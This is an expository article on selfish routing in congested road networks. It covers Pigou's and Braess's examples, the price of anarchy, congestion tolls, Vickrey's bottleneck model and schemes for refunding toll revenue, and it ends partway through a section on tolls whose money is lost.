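# Tolls, side payments and information as remedies for selfish routing

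## Selfish routing and the time it wastes

Selfish routing is a mathematical model of traffic on a congested network, in which each driver takes her quickest route, given what everyone else is doing. The resulting traffic usually wastes time. A planner who assigned the routes could get the same people to the same places in fewer total hours. Transport engineers and economists have worked with the model since the 1950s. Computer scientists took it up around 2000, because data networks get congested much as roads do. Navigation apps have probably made the model more realistic. *Selfish routing on transportation networks with supply and demand constraints* (Kibangou, 2024) cites the many motorists who now follow real-time directions as a reason to model traffic this way.

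### The model

A road network consists of junctions and the one-way links between them. Each driver has an origin and a destination, and a route is a chain of links from one to the other. Each link has a latency function l(x), which gives the travel time on the link when it carries an amount of traffic x. The usual mild assumptions are that l(x) is never negative, has no jumps, and never falls as traffic rises. A route's travel time is the sum of the times on its links.

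If x drivers each spend time l(x) on a link, together they spend x·l(x). Adding this up over all links gives the total travel time, and the traffic pattern with the lowest total is the system optimum.

Selfish routing is a congestion game, in which each player picks a set of resources (here, roads) and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it. In the nonatomic version, drivers form a continuum and each is too small to affect the delays alone. In the atomic version, the number of drivers is finite and each one measurably slows the others. Most of the theory starts from the nonatomic version because drivers in it can treat travel times as given when they compare routes.

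The idea of equilibrium comes from the British traffic researcher Wardrop, whose 1952 paper *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* described two ways traffic might spread over alternative routes. In the first, now called Wardrop equilibrium, all the routes in use take the same time, and no unused route would be quicker. In the second, the system optimum, the average journey time is as low as possible, which also minimises the total vehicle-hours spent on the road. Wardrop thought the first "quite a likely one in practice", because traffic should settle down once no driver can gain by switching routes. He admitted that drivers also care about the state of the road and the comfort of the drive, but left both out because he saw no easy way to allow for them.

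### Pigou's two roads

Two roads are enough for the two patterns to differ. Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist, described such a case in 1920 in *The Economics of Welfare*, using carts and no numbers. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, shows that Pigou used the roads only to illustrate a claim about industries with rising costs. The claim was wrong, and he dropped the example from the second edition. Transport economists revived it in the 1950s, and later writers supplied the figures that follow.

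All drivers want to get from the same start to the same finish, and they can choose between two roads. One is long and wide and takes 1 hour however many drivers use it. The other is short and narrow and takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it.

The narrow road never takes more than an hour, and it takes less than an hour whenever anyone takes the wide one. So every driver chooses the narrow road. It fills up, each trip takes 1 hour, and the total travel time (counting all drivers together as one unit) is 1.

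Now let a planner put a share x on the narrow road and the rest on the wide one. The total is

x·x + (1 − x)·1 = 1 − x + x².

The slope of this expression is 2x − 1, which is zero at x = 1/2. With the drivers split evenly, half of them take half an hour and half take an hour, for a total of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. This saves a thousand commuters 250 hours every morning, and no one's trip is longer than before. But only the drivers on the narrow road gain. Those on the wide road still take an hour when the narrow road would take them half as long, so if left alone they will switch to it until the saving is gone.

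Selfish routing wastes time because drivers ignore the delay they impose on others, which economists call an externality. When one more driver joins a link, she spends l(x) of her own time there. She also slows each of the x drivers already on it by l'(x), the slope of the latency function, which adds x·l'(x) to their total time. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, call this second term the "conscientious" one, and selfish drivers leave it out. On Pigou's narrow road at full load, a driver's own time is 1 and the delay she adds for the rest is also 1. Her trip therefore adds 2 to the group's total travel time, whereas taking the wide road would add 1. At the even split, the two terms are 1/2 each, so a trip on either road adds 1 and moving drivers between the roads can't reduce the total.

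The same holds for networks with more than two roads. At a Wardrop equilibrium, l is equal along all the routes in use between two points. At the system optimum, l + x·l' is equal along all the routes in use, provided that x·l(x) is convex, meaning its slope never falls. The optimum is therefore the equilibrium that drivers would reach if they added the delay they cause others to their own travel time.

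It also follows that congestion by itself need not waste time in this sense. Suppose the travel time on every link is proportional to its traffic, with no fixed part. Adding the conscientious term to the travel time then doubles the total for every route, so the ranking of routes stays the same and equilibrium and optimum coincide. Time is wasted when congestion accounts for a larger share of the trip on one route than on another. Pigou's two roads are an extreme case.

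### Braess's extra road

In Pigou's example, selfish routing lengthens some drivers' trips and leaves the others' unchanged. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess found in 1968 that it can lengthen everyone's trip, and that this can happen after a new road opens.

The standard version of his network has a start s, a finish t, and two junctions, v and w, between them. The links from s to v and from w to t are narrow and take x. The links from s to w and from v to t are wide and take 1. The two routes, through v and through w, each have one narrow link and one wide link. Drivers split evenly, so every trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2.

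Then someone builds a link from v to w that takes no time. A driver heading for w can take the wide link, which takes 1, or go through v, which takes at most 1, so going through v is never worse. Similarly, a driver at v does at least as well by crossing to w and taking the narrow link as by taking the wide link to t. So everyone goes from s to v to w to t, both narrow links carry the full load, and every trip takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, because those now take 2 as well. The best pattern is still the old even split, with the new link empty.

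In Braess's example, the effect of an extra link depends on the amount of traffic (*On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, English translation by Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005). With six units of traffic, the link raises every trip time from 83 to 92. With two units, everybody uses the link and trips take 52, whereas by the same formulas they would have taken 61 without it. With twenty units, nobody uses the link and it makes no difference. The link does harm only in the middle range, so a road that helped when it opened could do harm after traffic had grown. Braess does not consider this a true paradox. On his web page, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, he describes it as merely counterintuitive, a matter of distinguishing an equilibrium from an optimum.

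The effect also occurs outside traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a device in which a weight hangs from strings and springs. Cutting one taut string makes the weight rise. Force corresponds to traffic and length to travel time, so cutting the string corresponds to closing Braess's link.

### How bad it can get

The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. A value of 1 means that selfish routing wastes no time. Pigou's example gives 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3, and Braess's gives 2 ÷ (3/2) = 4/3.

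That is no coincidence. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that 4/3 is the most the ratio can be on any network whose latency functions are affine, meaning of the form ax + b with a and b not negative. A short proof starts from an inequality that Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, credits to Smith. Write x for the equilibrium traffic on a link and y for the optimal traffic on it. Equilibrium drivers are already on the quickest routes at the going travel times, so if those times stayed frozen, moving everyone to the optimal pattern could not lower the total:

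Σ x·l(x) ≤ Σ y·l(x).

With l(x) = ax + b, each term on the right equals y·l(y) + a·y(x − y). Since y(x − y) is at most x²/4 for any y, the right-hand side is at most the optimal total plus a quarter of Σ ax². That sum is at most the equilibrium total. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimal total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total, which makes it at most 4/3 of the optimal total.

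Nothing in this argument depends on the size or shape of the network. A city with thousands of junctions can do no worse than Pigou's two roads, as long as its latency functions are of the same kind. (The corresponding bound for finitely many drivers is higher.)

Steeper functions are another matter. Transport engineers often use formulas in which delay rises with the fourth power of traffic. Give Pigou's narrow road the latency x⁴, and everyone still takes it and still spends 1. A planner would leave about 67% of drivers on it, where the trip would now take only 0.2, and send the other 33% round by the wide road. The total falls to about 0.465, and the price of anarchy is about 2.15. A very steep road is almost free until it is almost full, so turning away a few drivers saves nearly everybody's time. For polynomials of degree p with no negative coefficients, Roughgarden gives the worst case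 as

1 / (1 − p·(p + 1)^(−(p + 1)/p)),

which grows without limit as p rises. There is one guarantee that survives even so. For latency functions of any steepness, Roughgarden and Tardos showed that selfish drivers spend no more time in total than the best possible routing would need for twice as much traffic.

These worst cases should not be read as estimates for a real city, where the possible saving depends on the place and the time of day. In Wardrop's hypothetical example with three routes, the optimum was not much better than the equilibrium. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites simulations of Braess's network in which simple, self-interested learning programs did significantly better than perfectly rational drivers would. Still, even a few per cent of a city's total driving time amounts to many hours, and *Controlling Traffic without Tolls*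 (2025) supports this point with an analysis of Singapore.

A planner can sometimes reduce travel times by closing roads, but Roughgarden shows that choosing the right ones is computationally hard. With affine latencies, leaving every road open gives a travel time at most 4/3 of what the best set of closures could achieve, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Closures also don't help on Pigou's two roads, where every trip still takes time 1 if either road is shut. A general remedy therefore has to change which routes drivers choose on the existing roads.

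### What selfish drivers minimise

To do that, a planner needs to be able to predict where drivers will go. Here the theory offers a piece of luck. Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten showed in 1956 that a Wardrop equilibrium minimises a certain quantity, as if a single mind had chosen it. The quantity, now called a potential function, is the sum over all links of

∫₀ˣ l(t) dt,

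the area under the latency function up to the current traffic x. On Pigou's roads this comes to x²/2 + (1 − x), which keeps falling until x = 1, where everyone is on the narrow road. The true total, x² + (1 − x), has its low point at x = 1/2. The two formulas differ only in the factor of one half, and all the waste in the example comes from that difference.

The economist Robert Rosenthal found the atomic counterpart in 1973. For each road, he added up the travel time with one car on it, with two cars, and so on up to the number actually there, and then summed over all roads. When one driver changes her route, this total changes by the same amount as her own travel time. Every selfish switch therefore lowers the total, and since the drivers can be arranged in only finitely many ways, the switching must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

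An equilibrium always exists, and in the nonatomic case all equilibria have the same travel times, so a designer has one prediction to plan around. Finding an equilibrium is a convex minimisation problem, which computers can solve well even for large networks. The designer can also test a change before making it, by widening a link or putting a charge on it in the model, minimising again, and seeing where the traffic goes. Shortcuts in the calculation can fail badly. Braess looked at a procedure that loads the traffic in small portions, each onto whichever route is quickest at that moment. On his own network at heavy traffic, this procedure puts cars on a route that carries none at equilibrium.

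*A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004) reports that the book had eight favourable reviews, but that no reviewer saw the importance of this result. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten offered no algorithm because they judged the computers of the day too primitive. The software that planners use eventually included a method from 1975.

The potential function relies on each driver delaying the others as much as they delay her, which is not the case when cars and trucks share a road. Boyce and colleagues describe the more general mathematics that later researchers developed for such cases. Kibangou raises a more basic objection, that travel time on real roads does not always rise with flow. In a jam, few cars get through and each takes a long time, so low flow can go with a slow trip as well as a fast one. Drivers also judge times imprecisely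 and may settle for a route that is only nearly the quickest. Researchers are still studying how this affects total travel time, as in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (2026). The standard model is best treated as a first approximation, good enough to show where the waste comes from and to compare ways of reducing it.

### Four remedies

A planner can charge drivers for the delay they cause. The marginal-cost toll, x·l'(x), equals that delay exactly, and Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003) call it an ancient strategy in *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing*. The planner can also pay drivers to take the slower road, or collect tolls and hand the money back. She can choose what to tell drivers about road conditions so that their own choices spread the traffic better. Or she can ration the fast road with credits or priority that cannot be bought,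 so that a driver who gives way one day goes first on another.

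## The case for tolls

On Pigou's narrow road, each driver delays the others and pays nothing for it. The oldest remedy is a toll. If the toll on every link equals the cost of the delay a driver causes others there, she will take the narrow road only when it is worth that much to her, and traffic will reach the system optimum without anyone directing it.

The economist William Vickrey spent decades arguing for tolls. In *Principles and Applications of Congestion Pricing*, Vickrey (1993) writes that travellers should weigh the advantages of a trip to themselves against the costs it imposes on others. He adds that an ideally competitive market would tend, on its own, to produce prices that make them do this. On this view, a free road at rush hour is underpriced, and queues form as a result.

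Much of the appeal of tolls is that the planner needs to know little about individual drivers. If she assigned routes on Pigou's two roads, she would have to decide every morning which half of the drivers takes the slow one, and only the drivers know who has a plane to catch and who is in no hurry. Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, argue that drivers who choose consistently among routes put "concealed but definite money values" on their time, even if they could not say what those values are. With a toll, the planner can make use of these values without having to collect them.

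A toll also affects decisions other than which route to take. It gives people a reason to share a car, travel an hour later, take the train or stay at home, and each person can choose whichever is least inconvenient.

### From carts to networks

Pigou gave the idea only a few lines in 1920. He wrote that a "rightly chosen measure of differential taxation" against the crowded road would improve on the natural state of affairs, but he gave no formula for it. *The Transition from Pigou’s Ideas on Road Pricing to Their Application* (2020) lists the economists who took up the idea over the following decades, among them Milton Friedman, Robert Solow and James Buchanan.

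The Chicago economist Frank Knight gave the first important reply in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost* (1924). He accepted that drivers would overcrowd the better road if it were free, but denied that the cure had to be a tax. He argued that a private owner would charge the right toll out of self-interest. In Pigou's two-road example, with the toll τ measured in hours, drivers enter the narrow road until x + τ = 1, so its traffic is 1 − τ and the owner collects τ(1 − τ). This revenue is largest at τ = 1/2, which puts half the drivers on each road, as the planner would. McDonald gives the general version. The owner can charge at most the time her road saves, 1 − l(x), so she maximises x·(1 − l(x)). Setting the derivative to zero gives a toll of x·l'(x).

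The argument holds only if the free road never gets congested. Suppose instead that the wide road takes m(y) hours with traffic y, and that m increases with y. An owner who raises her toll now pushes drivers onto the wide road, which slows it and makes her own road more attractive. By the same calculation, she charges x·l'(x) + x·m'(y). The efficient toll is x·l'(x) − y·m'(y), because the drivers she turns away delay others on the wide road. A private owner in this position therefore charges too much, and Knight's case for leaving tolls to the market is much weaker than his case for the toll itself.

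Most roads had no private owner, and economists set the example aside for thirty years. Alan Walters revived it in 1954. He thought the ideal charge would vary by road and hour, and proposed a rough substitute, a special licence for driving in central London between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. London introduced a very similar scheme in 2003. In 1956, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten extended the toll from two roads to a whole network, with a charge of x·l'(x) on each link.

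They knew that nobody was going to put a toll on every congested street. They concluded that when only some roads can have tolls, the best tolls are higher if congested free roads feed into the toll road, and lower if free roads compete with it. McDonald notes that they didn't derive this analytically. Later researchers did so for two roads, but finding the best tolls for a given subset of roads is computationally hard in general networks, according to the survey of earlier work in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini, 2017).

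The usual alternative to these remedies is to build more road, but in the two-road model this can fail to shorten trips. Suppose the narrow road takes 2x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it, and the wide one still takes 1. Half the drivers use the narrow road, and every trip takes an hour. If the narrow road is widened so that it takes only 1.5x hours, two-thirds of the drivers use it, and every trip still takes an hour. As long as anyone is left on the wide road, drivers switch to the narrow one until the improvement is gone. Anthony Downs described this in 1962 as a law of peak-hour expressways. With the right toll on the narrow road, the average trip takes 7/8 of an hour before the widening and 5/6 after it, so the toll reduces travel time even without the widening and allows the widening to reduce it further.

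### Why the toll works

The proof compares two conditions, one for the lowest total travel time and one for equilibrium.

Start from the system optimum and write x̂ for the traffic on each link. One more driver on a link adds l(x̂) + x̂·l'(x̂) to the total, her own time plus the delay she causes. Moving a few drivers from a route P in use to any other route Q between the same two points therefore saves that amount per driver on each link of P and adds it on each link of Q. Since no move can lower the total at the optimum, it must be that

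Σ over P of [l(x̂) + x̂·l'(x̂)] ≤ Σ over Q of [l(x̂) + x̂·l'(x̂)].

Now put a toll τ on each link, measured in time for the moment. Drivers are in equilibrium when none of them can lower her travel time plus tolls by switching, so for every route P in use and every alternative Q,

Σ over P of [l(x) + τ] ≤ Σ over Q of [l(x) + τ].

If the toll on every link is τ = x̂·l'(x̂), the conditions for equilibrium and optimality are identical at x = x̂, so the optimal traffic pattern is an equilibrium.

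Even if the drivers settle into some other equilibrium, their travel times will be the same as at the optimum. A fixed toll τ only adds a constant to the latency function of its link, so the potential function still works, with τ·x added for each link. All equilibria under the tolls therefore have the same travel times.

The toll has to equal the delay that one more driver would cause at the optimum, which is usually less than the delay she causes today. On Pigou's narrow road at full load, an extra driver adds a full hour to the others' combined travel time. A fixed toll of that size would empty the road, because even with no traffic, the narrow road plus the toll would be no better than the wide road. Total travel time would then be as high as with no toll. Finding x̂ more or less requires x·l(x) to be convex, although the proof does not. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing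 Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, report that no efficient algorithm can compute optimal tolls for arbitrary latency functions unless P = NP. When x·l(x) is convex, the computation is routine.

The same toll is right when people can also decide not to travel. A driver spends l(x̂) of her own time and pays a toll of x̂·l'(x̂), which together equal the full cost of her trip to the group. She goes only if the trip is worth at least that much to her.

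In Pigou's example, the narrow road carries half the traffic at the optimum and its latency has slope 1, so its toll is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The wide road's latency is constant, so its toll is zero. When a fraction x of the traffic takes the narrow road, its latency plus toll is x + 1/2, which equals the wide road's latency of 1 at x = 1/2. If the narrow road's latency is x⁴ instead, and x̂ is its optimal share of the traffic, the toll is 4x̂⁴ = 0.8, four times the road's latency of 0.2.

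In Braess's network, the optimum splits drivers evenly over the two old routes, so each narrow link carries 1/2 and has a toll of 1/2. The other links have constant travel times, so they have no toll. An old route then costs 1/2 in time and 1/2 in toll on its narrow link, plus 1 in time on the wide link, for a total of 2. The route over the new link uses both narrow links, so its time and tolls also total 2, and it would cost more than the old routes as soon as anyone took it. The new link therefore stays empty, and trips take 3/2 instead of the 2 they take without tolls.

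A toll of 1/2 on the new link alone also makes the even split an equilibrium. Nobody then uses the new link, so nobody pays, and every driver gets home half an hour sooner. Because a network often has more than one choice of optimal tolls, researchers have described the whole set with linear inequalities. A planner can then search the set for the tolls that raise the least money or require tollbooths on the fewest roads.

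Some of these tolls also work better than others when the traffic forecast is wrong. Suppose a planner expects only a quarter of the usual traffic on Pigou's roads and sets the narrow road's marginal-cost toll accordingly, at 1/4. If all the usual traffic arrives, three-quarters of it takes the narrow road, and the total travel time is 13/16, compared with 12/16 at the optimum and 16/16 with no toll. The toll therefore achieves three-quarters of the possible saving. A toll of 1/2 would have been right at any traffic level, because even when traffic is light it diverts nobody who should use the narrow road.

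Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that if every link has a latency of the form t + a·x^β, with the same exponent β, then every network has a set of tolls that is right at every level of demand. The tolls have to offset a fraction β/(β + 1) of the differences between routes in empty-road travel time. This fraction is 1/2 for Pigou's original roads and 4/5 for the version with the fourth power, as above. The formulas that engineers use for road delay have this form, so a planner who trusts them needs only the exponent and the time each link takes when empty. In some networks, a few of these tolls have to be negative, which means paying people to use a link. For any latency function of another form, there are two parallel roads, identical except for a fixed extra time on one of them, for which no single toll is right at every level of demand.

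### When drivers value time differently

The analysis so far has assumed that a toll is worth the same amount of time to everyone, such as half an hour. But real tolls are charged in money, and some people value an hour more than others do.

Suppose that 80% of the drivers on Pigou's roads value an hour at $10 and the other 20% at $40. The average is $16, so a planner might convert the half-hour toll into $8. The second group values 12 minutes at $8, so they all take the narrow road, where the trip takes 12 minutes with 20% of the drivers on it. The first group values 48 minutes at $8. Adding the 12-minute drive makes an hour, which is no better than the wide road, so they stay off the narrow one. Total travel time is then 0.84, whereas a $5 toll would bring it down to the minimum of 0.75. The toll needs to turn away exactly half of the drivers, so it should equal the median driver's value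 of half an hour.

The planner therefore has to know how time values are distributed across the population, but not any particular driver's value. This is easy to handle with two roads. On a network, a driver may pay several tolls on one trip, each toll affects drivers on many different routes, and the time value at which a driver is indifferent between two routes depends on which two routes they are. It isn't obvious that a single set of tolls can produce the right traffic on every road at once.

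In the 1970s researchers found a solution in which each driver pays a toll of x̂·l'(x̂) multiplied by her own value of time, so drivers pay different amounts for the same stretch of road. Cole and colleagues call this unsatisfying. The toll collector would have to know each driver's value of time, and drivers would have an incentive to understate it.

The simple toll works again if the planner instead aims to minimise the money value of the time lost, rather than total hours. One more driver on a link delays everyone there by l'(x), which costs them l'(x) times the sum of their values of time. That amount doesn't depend on who the extra driver is, so everyone can pay the same toll. In the example it is $8, the toll that looked too high earlier. The average driver then loses time worth $9.60, compared with $10.50 under the $5 toll, although total hours are lower with the $5 toll. This goal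 counts an hour of one group's time as much as four hours of the other's, and whether a public road should do so is a question of fairness that can't be settled mathematically.

Cole and colleagues kept minimizing total travel hours as the goal and asked whether one fixed toll per link, the same for everybody, could still bring about the optimum. They proved that it can when all drivers share an origin and destination. Their proof adjusts tolls by trial and error. It starts with any list of tolls and lets the drivers settle into equilibrium. It then changes each link's toll by x/x̂ − 1, where x is the link's equilibrium traffic and x̂ is its optimal traffic, so the toll rises if the link carries more than its optimal traffic and falls if it carries less. No toll may go below zero or above a ceiling T.

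This rule turns every list of tolls into another list, and small changes in the first make only small changes in the second. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind must leave at least one list unchanged. Under the tolls on that list, each link either carries its optimal traffic, carries more with its toll at the ceiling, or carries less with its toll at zero.

To rule out the bad cases, Cole and colleagues suppose that some link is overfull. Since the same number of drivers must cross the network as at the optimum, some other link alongside it must have too few drivers, and that link has no toll. They join such toll-free links into a way round that costs much less than T. If T is high enough, even the driver who values her time most would rather go round, so the overfull link would be empty, which is a contradiction. This completes the main argument, and limiting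 arguments then extend it from a few types of driver to any spread of time values. The ceiling they use is 3n³ times the longest time on any one link, priced at the highest value of time, where n is the number of junctions, and it is chosen for the proof rather than as an estimate of a real toll.

Under the resulting tolls, drivers who value time more take faster, more expensive routes. However, the theorem requires that every driver care about money to some extent. If employers reimbursed the tolls of more than half the drivers on Pigou's roads, for example, no toll could reduce the narrow road to half load.

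Brouwer's theorem proves that the tolls exist but does not provide a way to find them. Cole and colleagues showed that linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can compute the tolls when the number of driver types is limited and the latency functions are convex. They left open the case where drivers have many origins and destinations, as they do in any city.

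A year later, two papers at the same conference independently proved that optimal tolls exist in that case too. One was *Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games* (Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian, 2004), and the other was by George Karakostas and Stavros Kolliopoulos. Their proofs are constructive and, in outline, simpler. They fix travel times at their values in the optimum, then assign drivers to routes so that the total money value of their travel time is as low as possible, without letting any link carry more traffic than it does at the optimum. This is a linear program, and each link's limit has a shadow price, the amount by which the total would fall if the link could take one more unit of traffic. If the planner charges these shadow prices as tolls, the route the program gives each driver is also the best one for her. The tolls therefore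 affect which drivers use each link, while the amount of traffic on it stays at the level the planner chose.

Tolls can serve goals other than minimising total travel time, such as shortening the longest trip. Fleischer and colleagues show that tolls can produce any traffic pattern that minimises a measure which never falls when a link gets busier.

Fleischer and colleagues prove an upper limit on the tolls needed. It doesn't depend on the number of drivers or destinations, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network. In general the limit can't be much improved, because they also give an example that needs tolls of that order. The example is an abstract congestion game, so it doesn't show that any road network would need such tolls. Even so, the tolls that are proved to exist may be too high for a city to charge.

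Even moderate tolls can cancel out everything drivers gain in time. When the narrow road in Pigou's example has travel time x⁴, the toll cuts total travel time from 1 to about 0.465, but drivers pay about 0.535 in tolls. As a group, they are no better off unless the money is returned. Cole and colleagues looked for populations of drivers in which this burden never exceeds a fixed multiple of the optimal travel time in any network. Such populations exist, but they all include drivers who place arbitrarily little value on their time, and most plausible populations fail the test. The standard case for tolls therefore depends on treating the payment as a transfer rather than a loss, which is reasonable only if the money comes back to drivers in some form.

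### Vickrey's bottleneck

The model so far treats traffic on a link as constant, even during the morning rush. Vickrey's 1969 paper let traffic vary over time, which changed the analysis of what a toll can achieve.

In Vickrey's model, commuters pass a bottleneck, such as a bridge or a tunnel, that lets through a fixed number of cars per hour. If cars arrive faster than that, a queue forms. Everyone would like to get through at about the same time, but they can't all do so, so each commuter trades time in the queue against the inconvenience of being early or late. Vickrey spread out the commuters' preferred times, but later writers usually simplify by giving everyone the same one. *The Bottleneck Model* (Small 2015) reviews the theory that grew from this work.

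Suppose 6,000 commuters all want to get through a bottleneck at 9:00, and it lets through 3,000 an hour, so the rush lasts two hours. An hour of queuing costs each of them $20, an hour of being early $10 and an hour of being late $40, which are close to the ratios most simulations use. The first and last drivers meet no queue, so in equilibrium the first one's earliness must cost as much as the last one's lateness. The first therefore gets through at 7:24 and the last at 9:24, and each bears a cost of $16. Everyone else must also bear $16, or somebody would change their departure time. A driver who gets through at exactly 9:00 has no scheduling cost, so she must queue for $16 worth of time, which is 48 minutes.

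On average, half of the $16 is the cost of queuing and half is the cost of being early or late. Being early or late is unavoidable, because the bottleneck can't pass people any faster. The queuing is waste, since its only effect is to keep everyone from coming at 9:00.

A toll can replace the queue. It would start from zero at 7:24, rise by $10 an hour to $16 at 9:00, and fall back to zero by 9:24. At each moment, the toll equals the value of the time that a driver passing then used to spend queuing. Drivers are therefore willing to pass at the same times as before, but without queuing, and the one who passes at 9:00 leaves home 48 minutes later. The real cost of the rush falls from $96,000 to $48,000 a morning. The toll removes the queuing delay completely without changing when anyone arrives, whereas on Pigou's roads the optimum still kept half the drivers on a slow route.

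A driver's own delay can be a misleading guide to the delay she causes others. *Principles of Efficient Congestion Pricing* describes a bottleneck that runs at capacity from 7:00 to 10:00. A car that passes at 7:10 may wait only 5 minutes. But from then until 10:00 the queue is one car longer than it would have been, so the trip delays other drivers by a total of 2.83 vehicle-hours.

The tolled rush hour fits the earlier theory. The average scheduling cost is $8 and grows in proportion to the number of commuters. If the whole rush is treated as a single link with that cost, x·l'(x) is also $8, which is the average toll. Small notes that because the toll eliminates the queue, a casual observer might conclude that the toll is no longer necessary.

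Vickrey drew practical advice from the model. Nobody can predict the right tolls in advance, he thought, but the queue gives a first estimate. Measure the average delay at each time of day over a month or so, multiply by an average value of time, and charge that. Then raise the toll at times when a queue remains and lower it when the bottleneck has room to spare. The toll should change gradually, because a sudden jump would make drivers race to beat it, and a single peak rate could sacrifice half the gain or more. (Later work is kinder to simple tolls. In the numerical results of *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026), constant tolls leave total cost at most 8–25% above the minimum.)

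He also proposed an option for drivers who would rather wait than pay. They could wait in a lay-by for as long as the old queue would have taken, then use a voucher to pass at the old price, so the toll would make nobody worse off. This addresses the complaint that tolls push people off the road, although the lay-by would have to be large enough to hold everyone who chose to wait.

When drivers differ, the toll can lower scheduling costs as well as remove the queue. Without a toll, the people who get through near 9:00 are those who most mind a bad arrival time relative to an hour of queuing. Someone who minds queuing little can therefore take a good slot from someone with a more urgent appointment. The optimal toll gives the best slots to those who lose most by missing them, regardless of how much they mind queuing, as a planner would.

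The exact halving of costs is a result of the simplest version of the model. Most versions ignore the fact that real queues take up space and can block junctions further back. Demand also varies unpredictably from day to day. Small regards the model's equilibria as benchmarks that no real road will match exactly. The general point seems much more robust: a good part of the cost of congestion comes from people travelling at times they don't like, and measurements of travel time don't include it.

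### Tolls on a network through the day

A city is a network of bottlenecks, where the queue on one street feeds the next. There is much less theory about such networks. The engineering literature on dynamic road pricing is large, but most of it proposes a pricing rule and then tests it in a simulation, according to a survey quoted in *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (Graf, Harks and Schwarz, 2026).

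Some early results extend Vickrey's directly. Frascaria and Olver studied a network of his queues with one origin, one destination and identical drivers who choose when to leave. They showed how to compute the flow that minimizes total travel and scheduling costs, and that tolls can bring it about. Graf and colleagues ask more broadly which patterns of traffic over time, good or bad, tolls can produce. Their tolls may change from moment to moment, but everyone who enters a link at the same moment pays the same amount. Drivers may differ in how much they value their time.

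If all drivers are heading for the same destination and every link takes some time to drive even when empty, tolls can bring about any traffic flow over a finite period, provided that traffic reaching the destination stays there. This includes wasteful patterns as well as good ones, so the planner's difficulty in this setting is working out which pattern to aim for.

With several destinations, tolls can't produce every traffic pattern. The test for whether they can produce a given target resembles the linear program that Fleischer and colleagues used. It fixes travel times at their values in the target pattern at every moment of the day, then finds the cheapest ways to assign drivers to routes without putting more traffic on any link at any moment than the target does. Tolls can produce the target if and only if one of these cheapest assignments reproduces it. Graf and colleagues prove this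 under a technical condition on the optimisation problem, which they can verify in the usual cases only for a single destination. For identical drivers with a common destination, they also show how to construct the tolls explicitly.

These theorems establish that the target is an equilibrium under the tolls, but not that it is the only one. Uniqueness matters more in models of traffic over time than in the static model. Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch (2025), in *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls*, studied networks of Vickrey's queues in which each link has a constant toll. Without tolls, all equilibria cost drivers the same. With tolls, two equilibria on the same network can differ in cost, and traffic may never reach a steady state. Even if the tolls are calculated correctly, drivers could end up in a different equilibrium from the one the planner intended.

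## The case for paying drivers and returning toll money

A toll of 1/2 on Pigou's narrow road splits the drivers evenly and cuts total travel time from 1 to 3/4, yet no driver is better off. Those on the narrow road spend half an hour and pay a toll worth another half-hour, while those on the wide road still spend an hour. Half the drivers pay 1/2 each, so the revenue is 1/4, which equals the total time saved, and whoever receives the revenue gets the whole benefit of the toll.

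A planner who wants drivers to benefit can choose among several schemes. Drivers compare the two roads, so the traffic depends only on the difference in charges, which has to be 1/2. The planner could collect the toll and divide the revenue equally among all drivers. She could drop the toll and pay 1/2 to everyone who takes the wide road. Or she could charge 1/4 on the narrow road and pay 1/4 on the wide one. The table gives each driver's travel time plus payments, with money measured in hours.

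| Scheme | Driver on narrow road | Driver on wide road | Planner's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll of 1/2, revenue kept | 1 | 1 | +1/4 |
| Toll of 1/2, equal refunds | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Payment of 1/2 on the wide road | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Charge of 1/4, payment of 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

Drivers pay or receive the same net amounts under equal refunds as under the paired charge and payment, because a toll of 1/2 less a refund of 1/4 is a charge of 1/4. The schemes differ when traffic changes. If there are 20% more drivers, the extra ones all take the wide road, and the paired scheme collects 0.125 and pays out 0.175. Equal refunds always balance, because the planner divides whatever she has collected. *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier proposal for two parallel routes that avoids the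 problem by passing the toll revenue from the better route directly to the users of the worse one.

A toll still works when the money is returned to drivers, as long as a driver's refund doesn't depend on her route. She saves the full toll by avoiding the narrow road and gets practically the same refund either way. With only ten drivers, a tenth of her own toll would come back to her, which would weaken the toll a little, but with thousands of drivers this effect is negligible.

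### If the money is lost

Sometimes the planner can't return the money, or there is no money to return. For example, a planner might discourage drivers from using a road by making them wait at a barrier, which is a toll in time that nobody receives. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) therefore counted tolls as a loss in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* and asked whether they could still lower the total of travel time and tolls. They assumed that all drivers share an origin and destination and value time equally.

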